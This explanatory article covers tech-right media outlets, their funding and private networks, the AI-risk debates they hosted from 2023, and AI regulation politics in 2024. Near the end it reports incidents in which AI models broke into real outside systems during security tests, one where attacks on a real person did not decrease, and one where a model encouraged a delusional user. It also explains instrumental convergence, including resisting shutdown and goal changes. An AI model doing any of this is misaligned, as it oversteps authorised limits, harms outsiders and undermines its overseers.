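# Moment of Zen, Pirate Wires and the tech-right media, 2020 to 2026

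## The outlets, their hosts and their money, 2020 to 2023

Pirate Wires, Moment of Zen, Turpentine and The Ben & Marc Show are American media outlets that technology investors and founders created in the early 2020s, mainly for other people in their industry. They covered technology, business and politics, and spent a lot of time on artificial intelligence from 2023 on. Journalists often place them, or the people behind them, on the "tech right", a loose name for founders, investors and writers in US technology who moved toward the Republican Party or Donald Trump, mostly between 2020 and 2024. Some people given the label reject it.

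| Outlet | Form | Run by | Their other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate Wires | Newsletters, then a news site | Mike Solana | Founders Fund (venture capital) |
| Moment of Zen | Weekly podcast | Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero, Antonio García Martínez | Village Global (venture capital); Farcaster; Spindl |
| Turpentine | Podcast network, including Moment of Zen | Erik Torenberg | Village Global |
| The Ben & Marc Show | Podcast | Ben Horowitz, Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) |

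### The quarrel with the press

Technology founders enjoyed admiring coverage for much of the 2010s. Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg (2025), in *New Media*, date the break between tech and the press to 2017. Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), which introduces a Business Insider article by Zoë Bernard, gives a less sympathetic account, in which tech billionaires lost their "free pass from an uncritical media" and responded by launching their own podcasts and channels. Both accounts describe coverage becoming harsher, but they differ on whether the press had become hostile or had only stopped being deferential.

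The pandemic and the protests of 2020 made the quarrel worse. Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025) reports that executives commiserated in private over employees who wanted them to declare support for Black Lives Matter, and that one participant described journalists as "out to get us". People in the industry began to talk about "going direct", or reaching an audience through their own channels instead of through journalists. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had done some of this since its founding in 2009. Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) recall in *Introducing Erik Torenberg* that the firm sometimes described itself as "a media company that monetizes via investing". When a16z brought back its podcast in November 2022, Andreessen and Smith (2022) presented it in *Why Technology Still Matters with Marc Andreessen* as an answer to coverage "lined with pessimism".

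Investors also had a business reason to own podcasts, apart from any grievance with the press. An investor with an audience can offer startups publicity and may hear about good ones early. In *Introducing Turpentine*, the June 2023 launch post, Torenberg called distribution "one of the biggest value-adds to startups".

### Pirate Wires

Solana started a podcast called Problematic in March 2020 and the Pirate Wires newsletter that summer. *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, Suderman's 2022 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, identified him as a vice president at Founders Fund, the venture firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, where he ran branding. Lonsdale later introduced him as the firm's chief marketing officer in *Mike Solana on Exposing Government*. The newsletter began on Substack, a publishing platform in which Solana is also an investor. In the welcome note on the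 Pirate Wires site, he explained the project as a reaction to writers who, as he saw it, treated disorder in San Francisco as "not only normal, but necessary".

Pirate Wires used outside money to grow from a newsletter into a newsroom. In mid-2024, Solana wrote in *We Are the Media Now* (2024) that he had raised a round of financing 18 months earlier, or around the turn of 2023. A wiki entry on the company, *Pirate Wires*, names Founders Fund and Thiel as the newsletter's funders. According to Reletter's *Pirate Wires* listing, the staff during the Substack period included managing editor Brandon Gorrell and writers River Page and Sanjana Friedman. Solana then moved the publication to its own site and put it behind a paywall. In *About Us*, he describes four regular letters: the flagship, The Industry on the technology business, The White Pill on science, and Dolores Park on San Francisco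 politics.

A Pirate Wires subscription costs $20 a month or $120 a year. According to the wiki entry, its "paid newsletter" has more than 100,000 subscribers, but that figure probably includes free subscribers as well as paying ones. If 100,000 people each paid $120, subscriptions would bring in $12 million a year, a surprisingly large sum for a newsroom of this size.

Solana bases his case for subscriptions on what happened to web publishers in the 2010s. BuzzFeed and its rivals depended on Facebook for readers and on display advertising for money, and they lost both when Facebook began charging for reach. The New York Times had put up a paywall in 2011 and built email newsletters, so it could reach readers directly. Solana concluded that a news company needs distribution, paying readers and advertisements. He also argued that "nobody subscribes, for money, to nothing," so the company needs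 a point of view.

In the same essay, Solana asks rich people in technology to subscribe, give 20 subscriptions to friends, buy team subscriptions for their companies, and bring their scoops to Pirate Wires rather than to "journalists who hate you". Any trade publication depends to some extent on the industry it covers, but Pirate Wires' subjects, its sources, many of its hoped-for customers and its editor's employer all come from one small world. When it reported in December 2024 on a feud between two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, it disclosed that Polymarket was one of its advertisers. Christopher Beam raised the question of influence in an Atlantic profile in October 2024, and Solana maintained that the company was fully independent. He does criticize technology firms, and his essay points to hard coverage of Apple and Google, but criticizing a company in the Founders Fund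 portfolio would be a harder test of his independence.

### Moment of Zen and Turpentine

The first two episodes of Moment of Zen appeared on 27 and 30 December 2022, according to Podm8's episode listing, *Moment of Zen*. Marc Andreessen was the guest on both. The chapters of the first, *E1 w/ Marc Andreessen on SBF/FTX, Twitter, and Open AI/Chat GPT*, cover the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, Elon Musk's Twitter, open and closed AI, and the role of government regulation. The opening chapter, "All-in Tribute", refers to All-In, a podcast by four investors that already had a large audience for similar discussions.

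Romero had been an executive at the crypto exchange Coinbase and was building Farcaster, a social network that no single company is meant to control. García Martínez had worked on advertising at Facebook and was running Spindl, an advertising startup for crypto companies. Torenberg had been the first employee of Product Hunt, a site where startups show off new products, before he co-founded On Deck, a network for founders, and the venture firm Village Global. The three hosts introduced themselves in part of a January 2023 episode of Moment of Zen, *USA vs Europe, Zeihan & Fukuyama, Reforming institutions vs starting new ones*. Its chapters include "How about we just don't get canceled?", near the end, and "Being in the arena as a requisite to comment".

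Episodes usually lasted one to two hours, though a conversation with Balaji Srinivasan, the former chief technology officer of Coinbase, lasted nearly four and a half. The audience was modest by the standards of All-In, so any influence the show had came from who its listeners and guests were. Pod Engine's *Moment of Zen* profile lists 234 episodes between December 2022 and August 2025 and about 1.37 million YouTube views, an average of fewer than 6,000 per episode. Those figures exclude audio downloads, which many podcast listeners use.

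Torenberg made Moment of Zen one of the first three shows of Turpentine, a company he announced in June 2023 as "decisively pro-tech" and comparable to the sports outlets The Ringer and Barstool. The others were Upstream, his own interview show, and The Cognitive Revolution, on which he and Nathan Labenz interviewed people building AI. The name Turpentine comes from a remark attributed to Picasso that critics talk about form and meaning when they meet, while artists talk about where to buy cheap turpentine. The hosts would be practitioners with only a couple of hours a week to spare, so Turpentine would handle production and sales. It soon added Econ 102, with the economics writer Noah Smith, and Turpentine VC, a show "by investors, for investors" that Product Hunt's *Turpentine VC* (2023) page dates to August 2023.

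Sponsors paid for the shows. The launch post lists Secureframe, Mercury and Riverside, and the episode notes in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast "Moment of Zen"* add Vanta, NetSuite, Shopify and others, mostly companies that sell software to businesses. Torenberg had also invested in at least one sponsor. In an advertisement for Secureframe that My Podcast Data reproduces, he told listeners he believed in the company "so much that I invested in it" and recommended it to his portfolio companies.

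According to an undated plan by Torenberg, the business had 21 shows, four full-time staff and no outside investors. The plan was to use the shows to gather a trusted audience in some niche, then sell that audience other, more valuable products. The launch post also describes a media company as a "data acquisition asset", since its owner learns things about people and companies that can inform hiring and investing. The Turpentine Network, a membership group that took applications, put the plan into practice. By mid-2024 it advertised more than 400 founders and executives as members.

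Horowitz and Andreessen host The Ben & Marc Show and their firm, a16z, publishes it, which makes it the clearest example of going direct among the four. It needed no such plan because a16z makes its money from investments, so the show can pay for itself if it attracts founders or helps persuade people on issues that matter to the portfolio.

### Guests, chats and investments

These people were talking in private before most of the shows existed. In the spring of 2020 Sriram Krishnan, a technology executive who later became a partner at a16z and then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, started a WhatsApp group called "Build" with a dozen prominent figures from Silicon Valley. Andreessen loved it, Semafor reported, and within a year Krishnan had started dozens more. Torenberg separately started his own groups, using WhatsApp for technology and Signal, an encrypted messaging app,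 for some political discussion. Andreessen has written that the group chat era began in earnest in 2019 and that he spoke to Torenberg "nearly every day" from that year.

One early group, "Everything Is Fine", brought Andreessen and the conservative activist Christopher Rufo together with liberal and independent writers who had signed a July 2020 letter in Harper's Magazine defending open debate. It broke up a year later, after two members, Kmele Foster and Thomas Chatterton Williams, joined the never-Trump conservative David French and the liberal academic Jason Stanley in writing a New York Times essay against new laws restricting the teaching of "critical race theory". The conservatives in the group saw this as a betrayal. In May 2022 Andreessen asked the writer Richard Hanania to "make me a chat of smart right-wing people". Hanania added Torenberg, Katherine Boyle of a16z and several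 law students and court clerks, and later the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Hanania left in June 2023 after quarrelling with other members over Trump's false claims about the 2020 election.

Many of the same people were guests on Moment of Zen. Krishnan appeared in February 2023 and Hanania in June 2024. Boyle appeared with Solana in an episode that the show's site lists under December 2023. The show's newsletter also recommended Pirate Wires. Andreessen and Torenberg list nine companies among their co-investments, including the coding startup Replit, whose chief executive, Amjad Masad, was a guest twice in the podcast's first five weeks.

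Feed drops, in which one podcast republishes an episode or recording from elsewhere, made the circle look wider than it was. In 2023 Moment of Zen ran *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World*, a talk first held on Twitter, with a16z's permission. On three successive Saturdays in May and June 2024, it carried interviews with Joe Lonsdale, David Sacks and Srinivasan that dated from 2022 or 2023. Counting episodes therefore overstates how much independent discussion took place, because some conversations are counted twice.

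Semafor calls the chats the most important single place where Silicon Valley's turn toward Trump took shape. That is a strong claim, and it is hard to check because the chats' messages were automatically deleted. Ben Smith, who wrote the article, spoke to about 20 participants. Their testimony is good evidence of who was in which group, but weaker evidence of whether the chats changed anyone's politics, and they disagree about whose views shifted. Hanania remembers that Andreessen "radicalized over time", while a friend of Andreessen's says Hanania was the one who moved. Rufo told Smith he had joined to radicalize tech elites, but since that was his goal, he is not the best judge of whether he succeeded.

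### Tech right, libertarian, doomer

Publications disagree about how to describe Pirate Wires. The *Pirate Wires* wiki entry quotes The Guardian calling it a "conservative newsletter", UnHerd calling it "MAGA-adjacent" and Politico calling it "libertarian-leaning". Solana rejects the label "techno optimistic" because, he says, he criticizes technology companies all the time. His political opinions are also hard to classify. RealClearBooks' *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024) reprints the opening of Beam's profile, in which Solana calls Trump "the greatest clown in human history" and the court cases against Trump "fake show trials". He once held that the Capitol rioters of January 2021 should have been shot, but later took it back.

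Pirate Wires is more consistent in its targets than in its opinions. Bernard's list of those it has attacked includes Anthony Fauci, diversity programs at Google, the head of NPR and San Francisco's liberal politicians. The label "right" fits the publication because of whom it attacks, though Solana's general beliefs may well be libertarian. Solana has also sat on the board of the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, according to The Realignment's *Mike Solana Returns*.

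The label "tech right" fits Moment of Zen less well. Its hosts gave long chapters of a September 2023 episode to Srinivasan and to Curtis Yarvin, a writer who favors monarchy. Black describes Yarvin's influence on Thiel and Andreessen in *The Far-Right Guru Who Has Befriended Silicon Valley’s Extreme Factions*. But the show also featured Sam Harris, Jonathan Haidt and, repeatedly, Noah Smith, none of whom belongs to the Trump camp. The label fairly describes a large part of the hosts' social circle and the direction in which it was moving, but not everything on the show.

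In the AI episodes, people divided along different lines. "AI safety" is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from humans losing control of them. "Doomer" is its opponents' mocking term for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is an online movement, begun in 2022, that wants people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. By mid-2023, Moment of Zen's episode notes referred to the "doomer debates" the show had already held.

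## Arguments about AI risk, 2023 to spring 2024

### The Moment of Zen debates

Amjad Masad of Replit appeared on Moment of Zen on 8 January 2023, in an episode that Podm8 lists as "Amjad Masad on AGI as religion for nerds". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Masad returned on 29 January to debate Flo Crivello, a startup founder, and Nathan Labenz. Most of the half-hour version on The Cognitive Revolution was about business, with chapters on coding, whether startups or established companies would profit, and what investors should buy. García Martínez's skepticism about transhumanism took up about a minute.

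AI risk became the main subject in March. The founders of effective accelerationism, then known as Bayeslord and Beff Jezos, explained their aims to Andreessen in a public conversation on Twitter. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), one of them wants to contribute to the "techno-capital machine" rather than give control to "a few hall monitors". Jezos recalled that the name "effective accelerationism" began as a way to troll effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of AI safety research. Eight days later, on 11 March, the two founders debated Labenz for more than two hours in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). The episode includes an 18-minute chapter called "The case for AI safety".

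The transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*, recorded on 31 March 2023, is the fullest record of these early arguments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, had just published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, declined to sign and wrote in TIME that the letter was "asking for too little". In the debate, Labenz supported the pause, while Crivello and Anton Troynikov, co-founder of the AI database company Chroma, opposed it.

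Labenz had spent months as a "red teamer" for OpenAI, trying to make GPT-4 misbehave before its release. He thought it was safe to release, but only because its abilities were limited. Some harmful requests he had reported still worked on the public version with the same wording.

Labenz also argued that nobody could say in detail what the next model would do. OpenAI could forecast a model's average error as it grew, but not all of its particular abilities. In one test, somebody takes a bet at excellent odds and loses, and the model has to say whether taking the bet was right. Larger models had done worse on this test up to GPT-3, but GPT-4 got it almost perfectly right. One odd test is weak evidence that dangerous abilities will arrive suddenly, but it does show that a particular ability can jump even when average error changes smoothly.

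Crivello thought the danger was real too. He explained "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being shut down, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal. He put the existential risk at 5 to 10 percent. Labenz told him that at those odds he should be signing the letter. Crivello admitted he had considered it, but he feared that a temporary pause would become permanent, like airport security after the September 11 attacks. He also wanted OpenAI to build the first AGI because he trusted Sam Altman, its chief executive, more than the alternatives, though this didn't address how to make the system safe.

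Troynikov thought his disagreement with Crivello came down to whether intelligence is enough to manipulate the physical world at will. He thought it wasn't, because a hostile system would need electricity, cooling water and replacement parts, which people could withhold. Crivello answered that robots already have adequate bodies and lack only good software. Troynikov replied that modern industry needs equipment ranging from oil refineries to electron microscopes, and that "humanlike actuators" would not be enough to run it all.

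Yet Troynikov worried that someone without a doctorate in biology could make something deadly with help from a machine that reasons better than most people. By the end, all three guests accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, though they disagreed about how, and about whether a pause would help.

### Solana, Andreessen and Beff Jezos

Solana's writing on AI was less cheerful than his reputation might suggest. The subtitle of *Demonic*, from September 2022, describes generative art as "possibly a gateway to hell". In it, he imagined training a language model on his own work and having it draft essays for him. In *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, an essay from around January 2023, he predicted "neutral chaos" rather than utopia or extinction. He complained that AI companies had no plan for the technology beyond developing it, and that optimists had failed to describe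 an attractive future in which it dominates.

Solana discussed AI on Moment of Zen twice in spring 2023. *Mike Solana on SF Politics, Tech & Media fights, Tik Tok policy* (2023), from 7 April, was advertised as covering "why AI enthusiasts are losing", and one chapter title gives a possible reason: "AI criticism is coming from within tech". He returned on 26 May, after Congress had held hearings on AI, for *Mike Solana on Twitter under Elon, Sam Altman's PR strategy, political polarization* (2023). One chapter of that episode is titled "AI doomerism is just marketing for big AI", but the title doesn't show whether Solana or one of the hosts made that argument.

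Andreessen argued against AI fears at much greater length in an essay of nearly 7,000 words, which a16z published on 6 June 2023. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Thompson was a friendly interviewer who wrote in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that he generally agreed with Andreessen about AI.

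In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four. On jobs, for example, he argues that higher productivity lowers prices, so people have money to spend on other things, which creates new work. He accepts the fifth and proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defense. He also says that big companies and startups should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers.

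The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's essay with replies and noticed that its description of AI changes to suit the argument. Andreessen calls AI "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" when he describes its benefits, but says it is only math and code, no more likely to come alive than a toaster, when he dismisses its dangers. The inconsistency matters because a system capable enough to tutor every child and advise generals is also capable enough to do serious damage, whether or not it is alive.

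The firm has kept promoting the essay. Andreessen discussed it with his partner Martin Casado that June in The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). The firm rereleased the conversation on 5 January 2026, with a summary that calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced".

In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon, co-founder of the computing startup Extropic, was behind the Beff Jezos account. Andreessen had called the account a "patron saint of techno-optimism", while detractors found it "absolutely toxic for the AI discourse", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Moment of Zen interviewed Verdon in December 2023 about losing his anonymity. It returned to e/acc in January 2024, and in April it republished a debate from Bankless, a crypto podcast.

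Verdon also debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety startup Conjecture. One reader's comment on *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* criticized the e/acc preference for whatever grows fastest, saying that the usual word for such a thing is "cancer" and that it tends to kill its host. The comparison is crude, but it points to a real gap in e/acc, since growth that benefits whatever is growing can harm everyone else.

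### Labenz's part

Labenz argued from inside the network for taking AI risk seriously, though he told listeners he was "extremely enthusiastic" about what AI could do in the next few years. He tended to be outnumbered in Moment of Zen's debates, facing two e/acc founders in March and two opponents of the pause three weeks later. Mofibo also lists an episode on "AI Gods" with him and Balaji Srinivasan, soon after the Verdon interview.

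Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI could well end in catastrophe, had more time on The Cognitive Revolution, where the episode *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* lasted more than two and a half hours. He objected there to people who treat alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend, as "some sort of weird Boolean", either solved or unsolved.

Labenz kept inviting such guests. In *Why I'm Happy the Government Banned Fable*, a 2026 transcript, he introduces Shapira as a guest. Shapira hosts a YouTube channel on which people debate how likely AI is to cause doom. So Turpentine's founder was helping to produce the safety side's arguments as well as the attacks on them, though someone who listened only to Moment of Zen would have heard less from the safety side.

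### Fear of AI as a religion

Andreessen made the religious comparison most fully. He took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserted AI terms in brackets, casting bans and airstrikes on data centers as the dramatic events that could change the world. He called "AI risk" a cult and noted that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had donated to it.

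Part of this argument is stronger and doesn't depend on the claim about a cult. Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis the doomers had and what would prove them wrong. Troynikov had already made a similar point in the pause debate. He had criticized a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory and ends up with tiny factories that kill everyone. He argued that complex plans have more ways to fail. Defenders told him that the scenario was only an example and that the AI could do anything. Troynikov answered that, if so, nobody can assess the risk, because the imagined machine has become a "dark wizard".

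Crivello replied that people should understand the safety argument before dismissing it. Yudkowsky had no competing company to protect and had held his view for 20 years. Jacobs said more bluntly that calling people cultists does not answer whether AI will kill us all. His point carries some weight because he himself saw no plausible way for that to happen.

AI enthusiasts often use religious language too. Verdon wrote of building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us", and Andreessen promised children a machine version of "infinite love". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds a dream of paradise in the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. If sounding religious discredits a prediction about AI, many of the hopeful predictions are discredited too.

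Andreessen's demand for tests has since been partly answered. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute replayed a separate incident, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. According to a summary by The AI Daily Brief, an OpenAI agent also caused a security breach.

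These incidents are strong evidence against Andreessen's assurance that AI is simply "controlled by people". A system can do harm its operators never intended without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense. The incidents are much weaker evidence for Crivello's story, in which an AI pretends to be weak while it secretly prepares to kill everyone. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and human error had made internet access possible.

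### Safety rules as protection for incumbents

Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from economists. Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few large AI companies and kept out startups and open-source rivals.

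The argument is strong because it holds even if the Baptists are right. Even a justified fear could lead to "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. Troynikov had raised a narrower suspicion about the pause letter, that dominant organizations might be using "the shield of safety" against competitors. He stressed that this was the least charitable reading.

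Labenz had a good answer on the letter itself. He guessed that perhaps five organizations could train a model bigger than GPT-4 within six months, so a pause would leave nearly everyone else unaffected and might let some of them catch up with OpenAI. A company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for that. His answer doesn't cover a permanent licensing system, which could well favor companies with large legal departments.

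Andreessen's historical example is less convincing than the theory. He points out that the big banks are much larger than they were before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, but he does not show that the law caused their growth. He also calls people who receive salaries or grants to "foster AI panic" probable bootleggers. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offered as proof and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI alongside their concerns. He added that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he gets richer as AI succeeds.

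Later evidence is mixed. Safety rules can exempt small companies. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, applied only to developers of the most expensive models. But some people at the leading labs do ask for government action. The AI Daily Brief's summary lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI among the signatories of a 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories could stop the work themselves. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, defended it as contingency planning rather than a call for an immediate pause.

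Sinofsky's objection overlooks competition. A lab that stops alone falls behind the others, so a sincere researcher could reasonably want a rule that binds them all. A bootlegger might want one too, so the wording of a rule is better evidence than its supporters' motives.

### Control of AI as control of speech

In February 2023, Moment of Zen ran an episode with the writer Brian Chau called "Why is ChatGPT so woke". Andreessen later generalized the complaint. He had watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove content, and he thought every framework for restricting the worst speech would expand without limit. He argued that AI mattered more than social media because it would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he urged readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

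Part of his account rests on the mistaken claim that "AI safety" was the term of people who feared extinction, and "AI alignment" the term of people worried about hate speech and misinformation. Troynikov and Crivello had used "alignment" for Yudkowsky's kind of research two months earlier, and Solana had used it for the danger that a badly trained machine might turn everyone into paperclips. Jacobs objected to treating the two groups as one, since Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke".

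Solana's version in *Chaos* is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Someone has to choose what an AI lawyer, teacher or doctor learns from. An AI judge trained on past interpretations of the Constitution would have to favor some of them over others. Solana feared that the machine would give such human choices a "veneer of impartiality" and so disguise the rule of "our programming kings". Since a few companies controlled the most powerful models, the alignment he cared about was between the people who controlled AI and everybody else.

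Companies do exercise this control, sometimes over trivial things. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had repeatedly instructed a coding model, Codex 5.5, not to bring up goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they were relevant. OpenAI did this without a regulator's request. Blocking safety laws would leave this control with the companies. The speech argument therefore supports Andreessen's defense of open-source models, which give users an alternative, better than it supports his broader case for leaving the big developers alone.

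Leaving a model's speech alone may not be safe either. In May 2025, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein abundance rebrand* (2025), Solana described his first genuine moment of concern about AI risk. He had watched a model encourage a user who seemed to have delusions of grandeur. Preventing that requires someone to decide what the model should say to such a person.

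### China and the cost of slowing down

In the pause debate, Crivello argued that a six-month pause would achieve little "because China is not going to pause it". Troynikov developed the argument further, saying that the developers who agreed to stop would be the ones who cared about safety, and that they would lose the chance to study new systems while less careful developers kept building them.

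Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He argued that China's Communist Party saw AI as a tool for controlling its population and intended to spread that model abroad, and he took his strategy from Ronald Reagan's line on the Cold War, "We win, they lose." This assumes that one side can win lasting dominance, but elsewhere in the essay he argues against restrictions by saying that AI is "like air" and that only a totalitarian world government could stop it from spreading. If AI does spread that easily, an American lead may not last long, however fast American companies build.

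Labenz didn't dispute that rivals might gain some ground, but he asked what harm a six-month moratorium would do when so few organizations could train a larger model and OpenAI would probably still be ahead at the end. GPT-4 had barely reached most of its possible users, and researchers could use the time to study how it worked. Troynikov conceded that a moratorium was probably the easiest way for the world to show it could cooperate on AI at all.

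No general pause followed, so nobody knows whether Chinese developers would have ignored one. By December 2026 the best models with openly downloadable weights were Chinese, some months behind the strongest American systems. If the gap was about that size in 2023, a pause that only American companies observed could have closed much of it. That makes Crivello's worry a reasonable argument against a one-sided pause, but an agreement that included China would not have the same drawback.

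Labenz continued to explore that possibility in August 2024, when he discussed the AI arms race on Moment of Zen with Joshua Steinman, a cybersecurity official in Trump's first administration. My Podcast Data's chapter list for the episode includes "Olive Branches and China's Leadership" and "Arms Reduction Treaties and Reality".

Two years later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz proposed some concrete steps to Labenz. He opposed laws that dictate training techniques, because governments are slow to undo bad requirements, and preferred holding developers strictly liable for what their systems do. He thought the easiest first step was an antitrust waiver to let American labs test each other's models and make safety agreements. After that, he would open the same channels to China and prepare the physical infrastructure for checking that each side kept its word.

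## AI regulation and the 2024 election

### The Little Tech Agenda

On 5 July 2024, the founders of a16z turned their complaints about regulation into a political program with *The Little Tech Agenda*. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) used "Little Tech" to mean startups, "as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents", and called bad government policy the biggest threat startups faced. They promised to back politicians who supported startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of party or the politicians' other views.

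Their complaints went well beyond AI. They wrote that federal agencies had investigated and threatened blockchain companies and were getting permission to do the same to AI companies. They accused regulators of pressing banks to drop startups, and the government of buying too much military technology from established suppliers. They also objected to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold.

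Andreessen and Horowitz also wanted regulators to stop blocking big companies from buying startups. This fits badly with their other complaints, because a sale that pays Little Tech's founders and investors can also help Big Tech by removing a competitor. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, pointed out that Andreessen had been on Meta's board for years.

### The 16 July episode

Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) released *Trump Vs. Biden*, a special episode of The Ben & Marc Show. It came out three days after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally. According to chapter times from The Ben & Marc Show (2024), they spent about 15 minutes on crypto, 20 on AI and 13 on tax.

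They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of trying to crush the crypto industry through case-by-case enforcement. CryptoSlate's *Andreessen, Horowitz criticize Biden's crypto regulations, reveal why they backed Trump* adds that Andreessen called an SEC rule on banks holding customers' crypto deliberately harmful. Fortune's report on the episode pointed out that the hosts left out, among other things, the fraud at FTX and venture firms' role in the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Those events explain why regulators became stricter, though the hosts could still be right that the SEC should have written clearer rules.

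Andreessen said Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few big companies. Horowitz compared the administration to someone who outlaws cars because a manufacturer might one day build an uncontrollable one. He preferred to regulate problems as they appeared.

Andreessen said "the final straw for me" was the Treasury's proposal for a 25 percent tax that would reach unrealized gains for people worth more than $100 million. A founder who owned a fifth of a company valued at $1 billion would have $200 million on paper and could owe up to $50 million in cash. Andreessen thought this would force founders to keep selling shares. That would be a serious problem for startups, but the proposal let people with mostly illiquid wealth put off the tax on those assets until they sold, for an extra charge. Congress would also have had to pass it.

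The hosts also complained that they couldn't get some of the meetings they wanted. They had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, but had "attempted and failed" to meet Biden. Horowitz said he had asked Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, for a meeting at least half a dozen times, and had even enlisted Gensler's office mate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help.

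Trump, by contrast, had dined with them for three hours at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, about ten days earlier. Horowitz recalled Trump saying that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win because a Chinese victory would be worse. Horowitz called the comment insightful, although Trump was conceding a fear that Andreessen had spent much of his 2023 essay dismissing.

Andreessen then read a line from the Republican platform promising to "repeal the dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation". Masnick writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but in the exchange Masnick quotes, Andreessen says only that they had discussed these topics with Trump and "confirmed all this", so he may have been describing a policy that Trump's staff had already written. Trump's allies were working on AI policy anyway. Fast Company's *How Biden's AI policies pushed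 some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* mentions a draft executive order that former cabinet members had helped to write.

Finally, Horowitz endorsed Trump as "the right choice" for Little Tech and apologized to his mother, who he expected would be angry.

In June 2026, after the Trump administration had itself begun restricting AI models, Masnick concluded that the hosts had wanted access all along and that their policy arguments were an excuse. The episode gives him some support, since the hosts talked warmly about Trump's family and a trip with them to see a magician. But access and policy are hard to separate. Gensler was enforcing the rules the firm most disliked, so his refusal mattered to its business. On AI, the hosts had already met Raimondo, whose department ran the reporting system they objected to.

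The firm's largest political gift had gone to Fairshake, a political committee that supports or opposes candidates of either party according to their views on crypto. Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the episode that a16z had given it $44 million. In federal records, each founder accounted for $22 million of this, out of a little over $24 million that each had given in the election cycle. The founders also promised large donations to Trump's campaign, according to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024). In October, after Kamala Harris had become the Democratic candidate, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to her campaign as well. Fortune (2024) reported that he called it a personal gift to an old friend.

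### Who the AI rules would have covered

The 2023 executive order made developers report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to reach that threshold. Renting chips for that many hours at $2 an hour would cost about $140 million. A company with 10,000 chips would have to run them day and night for more than nine months.

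SB 1047 used the same threshold for operations but covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In her July guide for Pirate Wires, *California's Controversial AI Bill*, Friedman reported that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. Google's Gemini Ultra came closest, at about half that.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $1 an hour |
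|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the order and SB 1047 | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | $69 million |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 35 million | $69 million | $35 million |
| SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | $42 million | $21 million |

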